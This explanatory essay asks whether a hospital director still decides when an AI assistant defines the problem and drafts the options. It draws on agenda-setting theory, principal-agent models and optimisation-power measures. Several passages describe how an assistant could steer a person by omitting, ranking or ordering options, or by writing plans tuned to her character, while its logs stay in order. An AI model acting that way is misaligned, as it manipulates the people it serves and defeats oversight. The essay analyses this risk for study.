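# Whether the human remains the agent when AI supplies the options and the framing

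## What do we mean when we say a person decided?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system prepares a decision that a person then makes. Older, simpler systems supplied one input, such as a forecast or a risk score, and the person did the rest. Systems that run on large language models, which are programs that read and write ordinary text, can do much more of the preparation. They can describe the problem, condense the evidence, draw up the options and recommend one, after which the person picks. Whether that person is still the one deciding is a question of authorship. A person is the author of a decision when it comes from their own goals and judgment, rather than merely carrying their signature.

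Suppose a hospital director must cut £4 million from next year's budget. She gives an AI assistant 300 documents (accounts, staffing returns, waiting-list figures, meeting minutes) and gets back a briefing of a few pages. It defines the problem as saving £4 million within twelve months without closing the emergency department. It then summarises the documents and offers four plans: close a rehabilitation ward, merge the outpatient clinics of two sites, contract out the laboratory, or freeze recruitment. The assistant recommends the first. The director knows the rehabilitation ward well and does not want to lose it, so she picks the second plan and signs the order to merge the clinics.

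Ask her who decided and she will say that she did. She even turned down the advice.

### The stages of a decision

How good her answer is depends partly on how much of the process the word "decision" covers. In 1910 the American philosopher John Dewey described problem solving as a series of questions: what the problem is, what the alternatives are, and which alternative is best. Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and early AI, proposed a closely related division in 1960, which *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) quotes at length. *Intelligence*, a word Simon took from the military, is searching the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. *Design* is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and *choice* is selecting one of those available. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol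 and Adam, 2008) counts a fourth phase in his model, review.

The hospital case needs a slightly finer division, into five stages: noticing and defining the problem, gathering evidence, generating options, choosing, and carrying out the choice. The director noticed the problem, or her board told her about it, but the assistant defined it. It treated a £4 million gap as a twelve-month savings exercise, when the gap could also have led to a request to the funder for a second year or a search for new income. The assistant also went through the evidence and generated every option. Choosing was the only stage the director performed in full, though her staff will carry out the plan on her orders.

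The director could reply that the part she performed is the one that counts. Some research vocabulary supports her. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, which covers six years of work at the Decision Processes Laboratory, puts detecting a problem and generating possible acts among the mental processes that come before "the actual decision". If that usage is right, the assistant handled the preliminaries and the director decided.

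Simon's own account makes this hard to sustain, because he did not think the phases were separate blocks of work. He wrote that each phase is itself a complex decision-making process, with its own intelligence, design and choice, so that there are "wheels within wheels". The assistant made many choices in its design phase. In going from 300 documents to four plans, it dropped a great many possibilities that the director did not choose to drop and probably could not list. But her choice phase also included some intelligence and design, because she brought knowledge of the ward that may not have been in any of the documents. If she had spent the weekend telephoning clinic managers before signing, she would have done a good deal more of both, though from outside she would still have seemed only to pick one plan from a list. Counting stages gives a first impression of who did what, but it can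 overstate or understate her part in the decision.

Gorry and Morton used Simon's scheme to work out what computers should do for managers. They called a problem structured when somebody can write down rules for all of its phases. In simple stock control, for example, the system detects that stock has fallen to the re-order point, computes the quantity from a known formula and places the order. At the other end are problems that are new, consequential and hard to pin down. There, they thought, the human must supply the judgment and the insight into what the problem is, and a computer can only give access to data and display it usefully. Cutting £4 million from a hospital belongs at that end, so by their account the machine should only have given the director well-presented data. In the mixed case they discuss, where the problem is hard to find but easy to solve, they would have had person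 and machine search together and let the computer make the choice. The hospital does nearly the opposite. The machine defines the problem and designs the solutions, and the person makes the choice, which is the stage Gorry and Morton were most willing to give to the computer.

They also note, following the management scholar Robert Anthony, that it is hard to judge the quality of this kind of non-routine planning. Next year the director will know whether the clinics merged and what she saved, but not what the best plan she wasn't shown would have done.

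There is some reason to be suspicious of the scheme itself. In *Making Choices Rational*, Meyer and Werner use Simon as their example of how organisation theory and AI research came to share a picture of decision-making, and argue that such pictures shape how people decide. The assistant's briefing follows the textbook account in going from problem to evidence to options to recommendation. A reader who already thinks decisions look like this will find it natural to step in at the end, because the layout leaves an obvious place there for a human.

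### Three things "the agent" can mean

The word "agent" is more ambiguous than "decision". It can mean whoever acts and is answerable for the act, or whoever has the goals that the act serves. People who think about optimisation tend to use it for whatever did the searching, provided that a different search would have produced a different outcome.

Most of the time nobody needs to distinguish these senses. A man whose boiler breaks down rings round for prices, picks a new one and pays for it. He acts, his own house gets warm, and his phone calls determine which boilers he chooses from. "He decided" is true in every sense, and the language has never had much need for separate words.

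In the hospital case, the different senses of "decided" don't all apply equally to the director. She is answerable for the merger, since her name is on the order and she will face the staff of the two clinics. But the assistant did almost all of the search, reducing an enormous number of possible budgets to the four she chose from. Influence that comes from controlling which options anyone considers is called agenda power. It is harder to say whose goals the merger serves. The director wants a solvent hospital that treats people promptly, while the plans are designed to meet the objective in the briefing's first paragraph, which the assistant wrote. Her goals and that objective probably overlap a good deal, but nobody has checked how much.

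So two people can agree on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether she decided, because one is thinking about who signed and the other about who did the search. Many arguments about AI and human control have this form.

People chose from options drafted by others long before AI assistants, as ministers did when they signed what officials had written. Without the assistant, a finance team would have drafted the four plans and the director would still have picked one. But the people on that team had views about what the hospital was for, the director could ask them why the laboratory was on the list, and somebody could hold them to account if they had buried a better plan. When she replaces them with the assistant, the search continues, but the answerable people who used to do it are gone. Whether the assistant has goals in any full sense is a separate dispute. It is enough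 here that its search had a direction and that the director did not set all of it.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

A well-developed theory supports the sceptic's comparison with human subordinates. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, and they set out to explain how a person can have formal authority without real authority. They open with examples from companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

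Their model has a principal and an agent. In economics, the agent works on the principal's behalf, so in this literature the director would be the principal and the assistant the agent, which is nearly the reverse of ordinary speech. For clarity, we will call the principal the boss and the agent the subordinate.

At least three projects are possible, and they all look alike at first. The one that suits the boss best would bring her a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite gives him some private benefit, such as perks or a better career. If the firm adopts it, the boss gets on average a fraction α of B. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence. The boss and the subordinate then each put effort into investigating the projects. Each learns either what every project is worth or nothing at all. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The subordinate then reports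 as much of his findings as he chooses, and the boss picks a project or does nothing.

If the boss has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite project and can ignore her subordinate. If she has not, she is right to sign his proposal, which brings her αB on average. Picking blind would be worse than doing nothing, because at least one of the projects would hurt her badly. Real authority therefore shifts to the subordinate when he is better informed, even though no right is transferred. The boss can still overrule him, but without information of her own she has no good reason to.

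Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The boss then controls the outcome 20% of the time, the subordinate controls it 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% nothing happens. By the formula, raising her chance of being informed is worth (1 − αe)B to the boss per unit of probability, so one more percentage point is worth 0.28% of B. If the subordinate is perfectly informed and α is 0.95, the same percentage point is worth 0.05% of B. The boss gains less from looking for herself when the subordinate is better informed and his aims are closer to hers. If she rubber-stamps his proposals, she may be lazy, or she may have judged that checking them isn't worth the effort.

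Aghion and Tirole list circumstances that make a boss more likely to approve what she is given. An overloaded boss has too little time to learn about each project and ends up endorsing many that are not the best for her. Urgency has the same effect. They mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. A director with 300 documents and a budget deadline is both overloaded and rushed.

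A more surprising result in the paper is that, for given levels of effort, who holds the right to decide matters only when both parties are informed. If the boss has learned nothing on her own, transferring that right from her to the subordinate would not change any outcome.

The mechanism carries over to an AI assistant, since it needs only a better-informed party whose proposals are good enough on average. Two other parts of the model fit less well, and both give the director more reason to look for herself than the human boss has. In the model, the boss can gain from staying ignorant because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him puts in less work, but there seems little reason for an assistant to search less because the director reads the accounts. The model also takes α as given. A human boss can influence it through hiring, training and the design of careers, as Aghion and Tirole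 note, and has usually watched the subordinate at work for years, whereas the director can only guess at it. If her guess is too high, the same reasoning will wrongly lead her not to check.

She did overrule the recommendation, though, and that deserves some weight. The ward stays open because of what she herself knew about it. She had both formal and real authority over the choice among the four plans, but only formal authority over everything outside them. The basic model can't represent this mixture because it treats information as all or nothing, but a footnote comes close. In it, a boss who knows that one of the serious projects would harm her, but not which one, can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows her enough to rule it out. The director could likewise have sent the briefing back and asked which plans the assistant had rejected and why.

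### Centaurs and minotaurs

Military writers have raised the same issue by asking whether the human or the machine directs a human-machine team. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, popularised the *centaur*, a team in which a human directs machines, as the human half of the mythical creature directs the horse. One of his models is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It could fire without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse arrangement in much of land and naval warfare. They call it the *minotaur*, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body: machines choose the targets and set the goals, and humans carry, load and repair. Their main reason is that AI already does the thinking parts of warfare better than robots do the physical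 parts, and is improving faster, so it is easier to replace the officer than the soldier who hauls ammunition through mud. Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and from where, already run this way. They also argue that a force that waits for human judgment may lose to one that does not, and that commanders have a duty to spare their own troops. Finally, they think automation bias, people's tendency to trust a generally reliable system too much, will in time lead people to treat a machine's advice as an order.

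This is a forecast, supported mostly by analogy with civilian work. The point about automation bias matters most for the hospital because it makes the label depend on behaviour. Sparrow and Henschke say that if the person who must authorise each shot is unlikely ever to refuse, the team is a minotaur regardless of doctrine, and they suspect that Scharre's own example is one. They offer no figures on how often operators refuse. By that standard the director, who did refuse, looks like the head of a centaur.

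But the label also depends on whom one counts as part of the team, as Sparrow and Henschke concede. A squad of human soldiers led by an AI is a minotaur, but the same squad under a human colonel is part of a centaur. If the hospital's team is just the director and her assistant, a human is in charge. This is less clear if the team includes the clinic staff, who will spend the next year carrying out a plan that the assistant wrote. Both labels also assume that either the human or the machine is in charge, whereas the hospital seems to have both in charge. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that when a machine sends soldiers to their deaths, the law, if not morality, will hold a human further up the chain of command responsible. In the hospital that human is the director, and her board can dismiss her if the merger goes badly, regardless of who thought of it.

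## How much of a choice is settled by whoever picks the options?

The hospital director will answer for the merger, although the assistant decided which plans she saw. Political scientists were arguing about this kind of influence in the early 1960s, in a dispute over who ran American cities. Sociologists studying particular towns kept finding a small elite in charge, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. Robert Dahl, a leading political scientist who held the second view, studied New Haven, Connecticut. His rough test of a person's influence was how often they got an important policy adopted or blocked someone else's.

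Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that Dahl's test catches only one form of power. People also exercise power when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up. If they succeed, researchers have no decision to study. Dahl had judged one citizens' commission in New Haven virtually powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz thought the same record could equally fit a commission so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would have opposed.

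A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz used the term nondecision-making for the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The director's briefing had a gap of this kind. She never turned down the idea of asking the funder for a second year, because nobody suggested it to her. "Manipulating" suggests intent, but they had already allowed that people can dominate without being conscious of it, because nobody has seriously challenged them. By the same reasoning, an assistant could keep a plan off the agenda without anyone intending it.

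Their strict definition of power would still exclude the assistant, which threatens nobody. The definition requires a conflict of interests or values in which one side gives way for fear of losing something it values more. Agenda power is broader and needs no threat, but one of their warnings applies to it too. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass does not have power over Congress just because they all pass. Similarly, if the director accepts everything the assistant proposes, the assistant may be steering her or may have a good record of what she likes. To tell which, one needs to know what she would have picked from a fuller set of options.

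### Take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much the person who makes the proposal can gain. Their model was meant for American school districts and other local bodies, where a board proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, a fallback fixed by law applies, such as last year's budget or no spending. In the standard theory, two candidates competing for votes end up offering the budget the median voter wants, meaning the middle voter when all are ordered by preferred budget. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, the *setter*, has no competitor, so voters cannot hold out for that budget.

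The same logic applies to a single person. Suppose the director must decide how many clinic sessions a week the merged site will run. The two old sites run 80 between them, and that will continue if she decides nothing. She thinks 50 is right, and she likes a number less the further it is from 50. Since 80 is 30 away, she will accept anything from 20 to 80. The assistant proposes one figure, and 10 would best meet the savings target it has been given. If it proposes 10, she refuses and keeps 80. If it proposes 20, she is just willing to accept, and 21 would make sure of it.

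So she ends up 30 sessions away from what she wanted, as far as if nobody had proposed anything, even though she had a veto and used it sensibly. The setter gets the whole benefit of the change. In general, if her ideal is *m* and the fallback *q* is above it, she accepts anything between 2*m* − *q* and *q*. A setter who wants less than 2*m* − *q* gets exactly 2*m* − *q*.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the old sites ran 60 sessions, she would refuse anything below 40, so the setter would get 40. If they ran 95, she would accept 10, the setter's favourite. Romer and Rosenthal use the example of a highway department that offers to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition. They also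 doubted proposals then before Congress to review federal programmes from a zero base every five years. Where a majority could not bear to see a programme end, they thought the threat of a zero budget might help the agency proposing the budget. A hospital that must find £4 million by a deadline is in a similar position, because doing nothing is so bad that almost any plan that closes the gap looks acceptable.

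A setter can also gain by proposing nothing. If 90 sessions had best met the savings target, the setter's best choice would have been to let 80 stand.

The director had four plans to choose from, but if the assistant offers 20, 18, 15 and 12 sessions, she will pick 20 and be no better off than if it had offered only that plan. More options help her only if one of them is closer to 50.

If she can write in a number of her own, she writes 50, her preferred number, and the setter has no power, whatever the fallback and whatever the setter prefers. Romer and Rosenthal say the crucial feature of their model is "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives. Lowering those barriers only partly still limits the setter. If she cannot write in a number but a colleague can propose 40, she will refuse anything more than 10 away from 50, so the setter can do no better than 40.

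This remedy is easier to apply in the model than in a hospital. In the model everybody can see the whole number line, so she knows that 50 exists. In the hospital her alternatives are plans, and to add a fifth she would have to think of it, estimate its cost and check that it is legal. Romer and Rosenthal mention a similar obstacle in California's popular initiatives, where drafting a new alternative is expensive. The setter in their model also knows exactly what voters will accept. An assistant without that knowledge would need to leave a margin for error, which would work in her favour.

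The size of the harm also depends on how far the setter's preferences are from the chooser's. If the savings target had led to 50, she would have got 50 without doing anything. Romer and Rosenthal assumed a setter who wants the largest possible budget partly because it shows the effect clearly. They did not assume bad faith, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

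Their 1978 argument is theoretical, but they proposed a test. In Oregon, a formula based on each school district's 1916 spending set how much the board could raise without a vote. If their argument was right, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more, other things being equal, because their voters faced a worse fallback. They were still developing the test when they published.

### The order of votes

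When a group decides, the setter can win without leaving anything out. Suppose a committee of three must choose among three of the hospital plans and ranks them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Close the ward | Merge the clinics | Contract out the laboratory |
| Surgeon | Merge the clinics | Contract out the laboratory | Close the ward |
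| Nurse | Contract out the laboratory | Close the ward | Merge the clinics |

In a three-member committee, closing the ward beats merging the clinics by two votes to one, and merging the clinics beats contracting out the laboratory by the same margin, but contracting out the laboratory beats closing the ward. This is a majority cycle, and it can happen even when each member has a sensible ranking. If the chair puts two plans to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the plan she holds back wins every time. If she starts with the ward against the clinics, the ward wins and then loses to the laboratory. If she starts with the clinics against the laboratory, the ward wins overall, and if she starts with the laboratory against the ward, the clinics do.

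Members who know the order can resist the chair by voting strategically. If the laboratory is held back for the final round, the accountant can see that it will beat the ward. He can vote for the clinics in the first round, and they will then beat the laboratory, his last choice. But a chair who expects this can choose a different order and still make any of the three plans win.

The same circle can arise when one person decides alone. If the director compares plans two at a time and prefers whichever does better on two out of three criteria, such as cost, waiting times and staffing, the criteria can play the same role as the three members. An assistant that showed her the plans in pairs could then determine the result by choosing the order of the pairs.

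McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that someone who controls the sequence of majority votes can lead voters from any starting point to any other. The result applies when options vary along two or more dimensions, such as how much to cut and where to cut it, and no option beats all the others, which is almost always the case. It assumes that each voter prefers whichever point is nearer to their ideal and votes honestly at each step, and that the person controlling the sequence knows everyone's preferences. When the options lie on one line and each voter has a single favourite point, with support falling away on both sides of it, there is no cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much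 more general preferences. The sequence can even end at an option that every voter likes less than some other available one.

These theorems establish what is possible with an ideal agenda. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) examines how much of this would survive in practice. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings the status quo in last, so the final winner has to beat it. The setter can then do no better than offer, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, the option he likes best among those that beat the status quo, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Even with a free hand, he may need an impractically long series of votes, or one that jumps wildly about, to end up far from the middle of the voters' preferences. The paper measures his room for manoeuvre with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half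 of the voters' ideal points on either side. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to move the group away from the centre.

Strategic voting also limits the agenda setter's power, though perhaps less than theorists first thought. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that the usual results cover only one type of agenda, and that the agenda has more influence, even with strategic voters, once the other types that Congress uses are included. The setter is also limited by incomplete knowledge, since a committee chair rarely knows how every member ranks every option. An AI assistant that has processed years of the members' minutes and emails might come closer to knowing this.

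### Leaving out, ranking and explaining

*Towards Selection as Power* (2026), by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, defines agenda power for AI systems. It starts with *Y*, the set of all options that the law, company policy and practical limits allow. An AI agent presents a subset *S* ⊆ *Y* with a set of rationales, *R*(*S*). For the director, *S* is the four plans, *R*(*S*) is the briefing's case for each, and *Y* is every permissible way of saving the money, a set she has never seen.

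The agent has selection power when it alone controls which options in *Y* reach *S*. It can steer the outcome by leaving out admissible options, by scoring or ranking options to make some more likely to appear, or by shaping the rationales. In the clinic example, leaving every option except the number 20 out of *S* was enough to steer the outcome. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call one result *cosmetic alignment*, in which every surfaced option passes every rule and the logs and explanations are in order, but outcomes drift away from what the institution intended. An auditor could find each of the director's four plans lawful and properly costed and still learn nothing about the fifth.

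One proposal is to have a separate program with no objective of its own, rather than the AI, generate more candidates than needed. The AI scores each one and gives reasons for and against it, but cannot add or remove any. Fixed rules then filter the list, a weighted lottery makes the final selection, and a last check shuffles the order and blocks options that lack the required disclosures.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this design on fifteen simulated financial tasks with a small, fixed pool of candidates. Under simulated attempts to game it, the design stopped the scoring system from guaranteeing a place to the candidate it favoured, but the system could still tilt the odds considerably. They did not test leaving options out, because in their design the AI does not write the list. They assume that a human, influenced by the options and reasons on display, makes the final decision,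 but no human chose anything in the experiments. They also claim that in many regulated fields selection power is often a bigger risk than poor reasoning or wrong goals. This claim motivates the design, but the experiments do not compare those risks.

The assumption about omissions also moves the problem to whoever writes the candidate generator's rules and fills its pool. If nobody includes a request to the funder, the director will not see one. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz accept that their method redistributes influence but does not eliminate it.

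### When a shorter menu helps

Any shortlist leaves things out, but without one the director would have 300 documents to go through. There is also experimental evidence that people can do better when a machine removes some of their options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game.

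The board is a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the fire may spread from the others to healthy neighbours. If the player doesn't put a fire out, it burns itself out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

An AI trained on the game rates every burning tile, and the system rescales the ratings so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose only tiles rated within ε of the best. (The system also adds a tiny random boost to every tile but the top one, so that results change smoothly with ε.) If four tiles rate 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, an ε of 0.1 allows the first two, and an ε of 0.4 also allows the third. At ε = 0 the player can only carry out the AI's first choice, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile. Tiles the player cannot choose stay on the screen but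 are faded.

People did best with ε at around 0.1. On the paper's measure of reward, which falls with every tile that catches fire, they did 29.65% better than people playing with complete freedom and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The best setting could hardly do worse than either, because the scale runs from the AI alone to the human alone. But the experiment also showed that an intermediate setting did better than both, and that people contributed something even after the AI had ruled out most of the options it rated badly.

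The players contributed little, however. The AI alone was already far better than unaided players, so most of the 29.65% came from stopping people from making bad moves. Restricting people's options this way would be a mistake if they knew something the AI did not, as in Straitouri and colleagues' example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. In their game, the AI had access to the state of the board, and players had no private knowledge that a faded tile could stop them from using. The director does have private knowledge about the ward. If her assistant had worked like the wildfire system and rated only closing the ward highly, she could not have saved it.

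The experiment also used a single toy game, as the paper acknowledges, and its main text reports how well people played, not whether they felt free. Feeling free would be weak evidence anyway, because the director willingly accepts 20 sessions, and people don't resent missing an option they never heard of.

### Whose shortlist?

The wildfire players and the AI were working towards the same goal, and the players knew what it was. Straitouri and colleagues told them what score they were playing for and doubled the pay of the top tenth. Tiles faded because they did badly by a standard the players already had, whereas the assistant selected the director's plans by its own standard. Aghion and Tirole's congruence therefore matters for the menu as well as the recommendation. If the director had asked for every plan that saves £4 million while keeping the emergency department and the ward open,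 the assistant would have been carrying out her wishes, even if it had discarded a thousand other plans to make the list.

Even a criterion the director sets herself can be wrong or badly worded, and she is most likely to discover this by seeing what it excludes. The players could see the faded tiles, so someone who kept wanting one could at least suspect that the AI was missing something. The director did not see the rejected plans, so she could ask about an omission only if she already knew of it. A list of everything the assistant dropped might be as long as the documents it came from. A page that grouped the rejected plans and gave the reason for dropping each group would be more useful, though the assistant would also be choosing what went on that page.

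The director could have added a plan of her own, which no player in the game could do. That limit mattered little to the players, because every possible move was already on the board. In the clinic example, the right to add an option defeated the setter completely, but only because the person choosing knew that 50 was available. To write a fifth plan, the director needs to know the hospital herself or see some of what the assistant left out.

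## When an AI searches and a person selects, who did the choosing?

The AI narrowed a very large number of possible plans to four, and the director chose one of them. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a unit that might help work out how much of the choosing each did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, designed the unit to measure how powerful a goal-seeking process is. He was not trying to divide credit, but the arithmetic can be used for that too.

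Start by ranking every possible outcome from best to worst, according to somebody's preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. Reaching the second best of eight gives two eighths, or a quarter. Then ask how many times one would have to halve the whole set to get a target that small. Here the answer is two halvings, or two *bits*. If there are N outcomes, and r of them are at least as good as the one reached, the number of bits is

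log₂(N / r).

Suppose the hospital's budget plan is settled by twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether to close the rehabilitation ward and whether to freeze recruitment. That allows 1,048,576 different plans. Suppose also, for now, that the assistant knows the director's preferences perfectly and shows her the four plans she would like best. Even the worst of the four is the fourth best of all the plans, which counts as 18 bits. If she picks the best one, the total is 20 bits, of which the assistant supplied 18 and she supplied 2, or a tenth.

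The estimate of 2 bits for her choice is generous. If she had picked at random from the four, the result would have averaged about 18.85 bits, so her judgment added only 1.15 bits over chance.

The four plans may also be nearly the same. They could agree on eighteen of the twenty questions and differ only on whether the ward closes before Easter and whether staff get the news by letter. If the director doesn't care about either, the plans tie. Whichever she picks, four plans are at least as good as it, so the total is 18 bits and she has added nothing. This can easily happen because plans that resemble the best plan tend to score nearly as well. An assistant that simply lists its top four will therefore often list four versions of the same plan.

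But if she has even a faint preference on both points, the count goes back to 2 bits, because it depends only on how she ranks the plans, not on how much she prefers one to another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, similarly argues that coming second out of three should count for more when the second is almost as good as the first than when it is barely better than the third.

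Putting values on the plans gives a more sensible answer. Suppose a typical plan is worth 0 points to her and the best is worth 100. If the worst plan on her menu is worth 60, her picking can account for up to 40% of the gain. If it is worth 99, her picking can account for at most 1%. Her share falls towards zero as the four plans become closer in value.

The review tries measures that use values, and each has problems. One takes the value a person would expect by default, measured from the worst possible outcome, and calculates what fraction of it comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Adding a plan to burn the hospital down, even with no chance of it happening, shrinks almost every achievement to nothing, because nearly all the value now lies in avoiding the fire. Another measure, built on work by the AI researcher John Wentworth, converts values into probabilities. Its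 bits double if the director rates the same plans on a scale twice as long, though that length is arbitrary. The percentages in the last paragraph avoid both problems, but they depend on what counts as a typical plan.

### Out of how many?

The count of bits has the same weakness, since the starting set of 1,048,576 plans was an assumption. Any competent finance officer would reject most of those plans at a glance. Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to leave such options out when they judge how clever a solution is, so a solution that comes to a person without effort hardly seems clever, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. If the count starts from only the plans a competent person would take seriously, the director's share changes a great deal.

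| Plans in the starting set | Assistant's bits | Director's bits | Director's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Everyone behaves the same way in every row. The review replaces the bare count with a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if the person does the usual thing. This is more realistic because silly plans count for less, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. One commenter on the review thought finding the right default was essentially the entire problem. The commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that a measure can't distinguish the two cases unless it accounts for where the person started.

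For the hospital, a reasonable default might be the plans that the finance team would have drafted. Compared with those plans, the assistant may have added very little that was new, and the director's share of the choosing would be about the same as in previous years. But this comparison shows only what changed when the software replaced the team, not how much she was choosing before.

### Better for whom?

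The count also depends on whose ranking of the plans is used, and so far it has been hers. Suppose instead that the assistant ranks plans only by the cash they save within twelve months, while she cares most about how long patients wait, and that the two are unrelated. The assistant still cuts 1,048,576 plans to four, which is 18 bits by its own ranking, but by her ranking the four might as well be random. The best of four random plans lies, on average, about a fifth of the way down her list, and a plan at that point counts for 2.3 bits.

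The same search can be worth 18 bits or almost nothing, depending on whose preferences determine the ranking. If fast savings tend to lengthen the waits, all four plans may come from the bottom half of her list, and then even her favourite of the four is worth less than one bit. She is then like the voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model who has to choose between the setter's bad budgets.

The number of bits therefore measures how much the options were narrowed, but not whose goal the narrowing served. The assistant's 18 bits advanced the director's goal only if it filtered by her criterion. If it didn't, she used her 2 bits to pick the best of the options that remained.

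It is also hard to say who should get the credit for the 18. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the program had to search for a good move in every new game. Somebody impressed by its play might reasonably give the programmers all the credit. In the hospital, the credit could similarly go to the assistant's developers, or to the director who put it to work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person can buy a phone instead of designing one. But a shopper who buys a phone doesn't become its designer. She can claim only to have chosen that phone over others, and the strength of that claim depends on how many phones she looked at and what she was looking for.

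### The case for the person who picks

According to an old argument, whoever selects deserves most of the credit. At a conference on invention in Paris in the 1930s, the French poet Paul Valéry remarked that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose, recognising what matters in the material the first has supplied. Information Philosopher's *What If?* recounts that the conference was discussing the mathematician Henri Poincaré's idea that the unconscious throws up random combinations of ideas, from which the mind then selects. On this view, combinations are easy to produce, and supplying them is not the same as choosing, just as compiling a book of baby names is not the same as naming a child.

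In 1978 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used Valéry's remark in a model of how people make decisions, which *Extract 10* (2015) quotes at length. When someone faces an important decision, a "consideration-generator", whose output depends partly on chance, produces a series of considerations. The person rejects some at once as irrelevant, consciously or unconsciously, and reasons with the rest. Intelligence makes the difference in these later steps. If the person is mostly reasonable, the considerations they kept explain what they finally do. Dennett thought the model's most important advantage might be that it gave some account of the intuition that people's moral decisions are their own.

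This sounds like good news for the director. The assistant put together combinations, and she recognised that the ward was what mattered to her.

The trouble is that Dennett's generator doesn't do any choosing. He says the model would work as well if what occurred to a person depended on the position of the planets or on what they had for breakfast. A generator like that contributes no bits to the selection, so the person does all of it. The name book is similar, because it lists thousands of names in alphabetical order and leaves the choice to the parents. If the child's grandmother instead gives them four names, all from her side of the family, it is much less clear that the parents chose the name, although they still picked it.

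A defender of the picker can reply that people are also selective when they generate options. On her own, the director would have thought of only a few plans, and her years of running hospitals would have determined which. That is a fair point, so a selective generator doesn't disqualify her as the one who chose. But her own habits of mind come from her training, her mistakes and her opinions about hospitals. Dennett counted it in favour of his model that moral education could make a difference to what a person decides. Her upbringing shaped her own first thoughts about the budget but not the assistant's suggestions.

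The philosopher Robert Kane objected that in Dennett's model, a person's character and values determine which option they take once the options are in place. Dennett accepted that, but Kane thought free will needed something more. If the options arrive partly by chance, nobody is using the person's character to get a particular result. The objection matters more when an AI system supplies the options, because a system with enough information about the director's character could use it to steer her. It could predict which of any four plans she would take and write the plans to produce a particular choice, and her selection would still be intelligent and in character. The picker's claim to have made the choice is therefore strongest when the generator doesn't favor any option, and it weakens as the generator becomes both selective and well informed about her.

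Dennett also pointed to the choices that surround the final one. A person decides to stop deliberating, knowing that they could go on, or decides to ignore certain lines of inquiry, and accepts responsibility for the result. He thought these choices were often more important to the sense of free will than the final one. In the hospital, the assistant made most of them. It stopped at four plans and ignored new income. The director also made a real decision to stop when she judged the briefing good enough to sign, but she didn't know which lines of inquiry were still open.

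### A tool that only shows plans

In 2011 and 2012, people concerned with the safety of advanced AI argued about whether it matters that a machine only proposes what to do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, the AI-risk charity where Yudkowsky worked. The argument began in his emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a very capable AI that would work like Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program returns instructions and a picture of what following them would lead to. The user can then add constraints or ask again, and Google Maps never drives the car.

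Karnofsky sketched the planner in a few lines of code. It works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn objected that somebody could easily add a small program to carry out whatever the planner recommended. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true.

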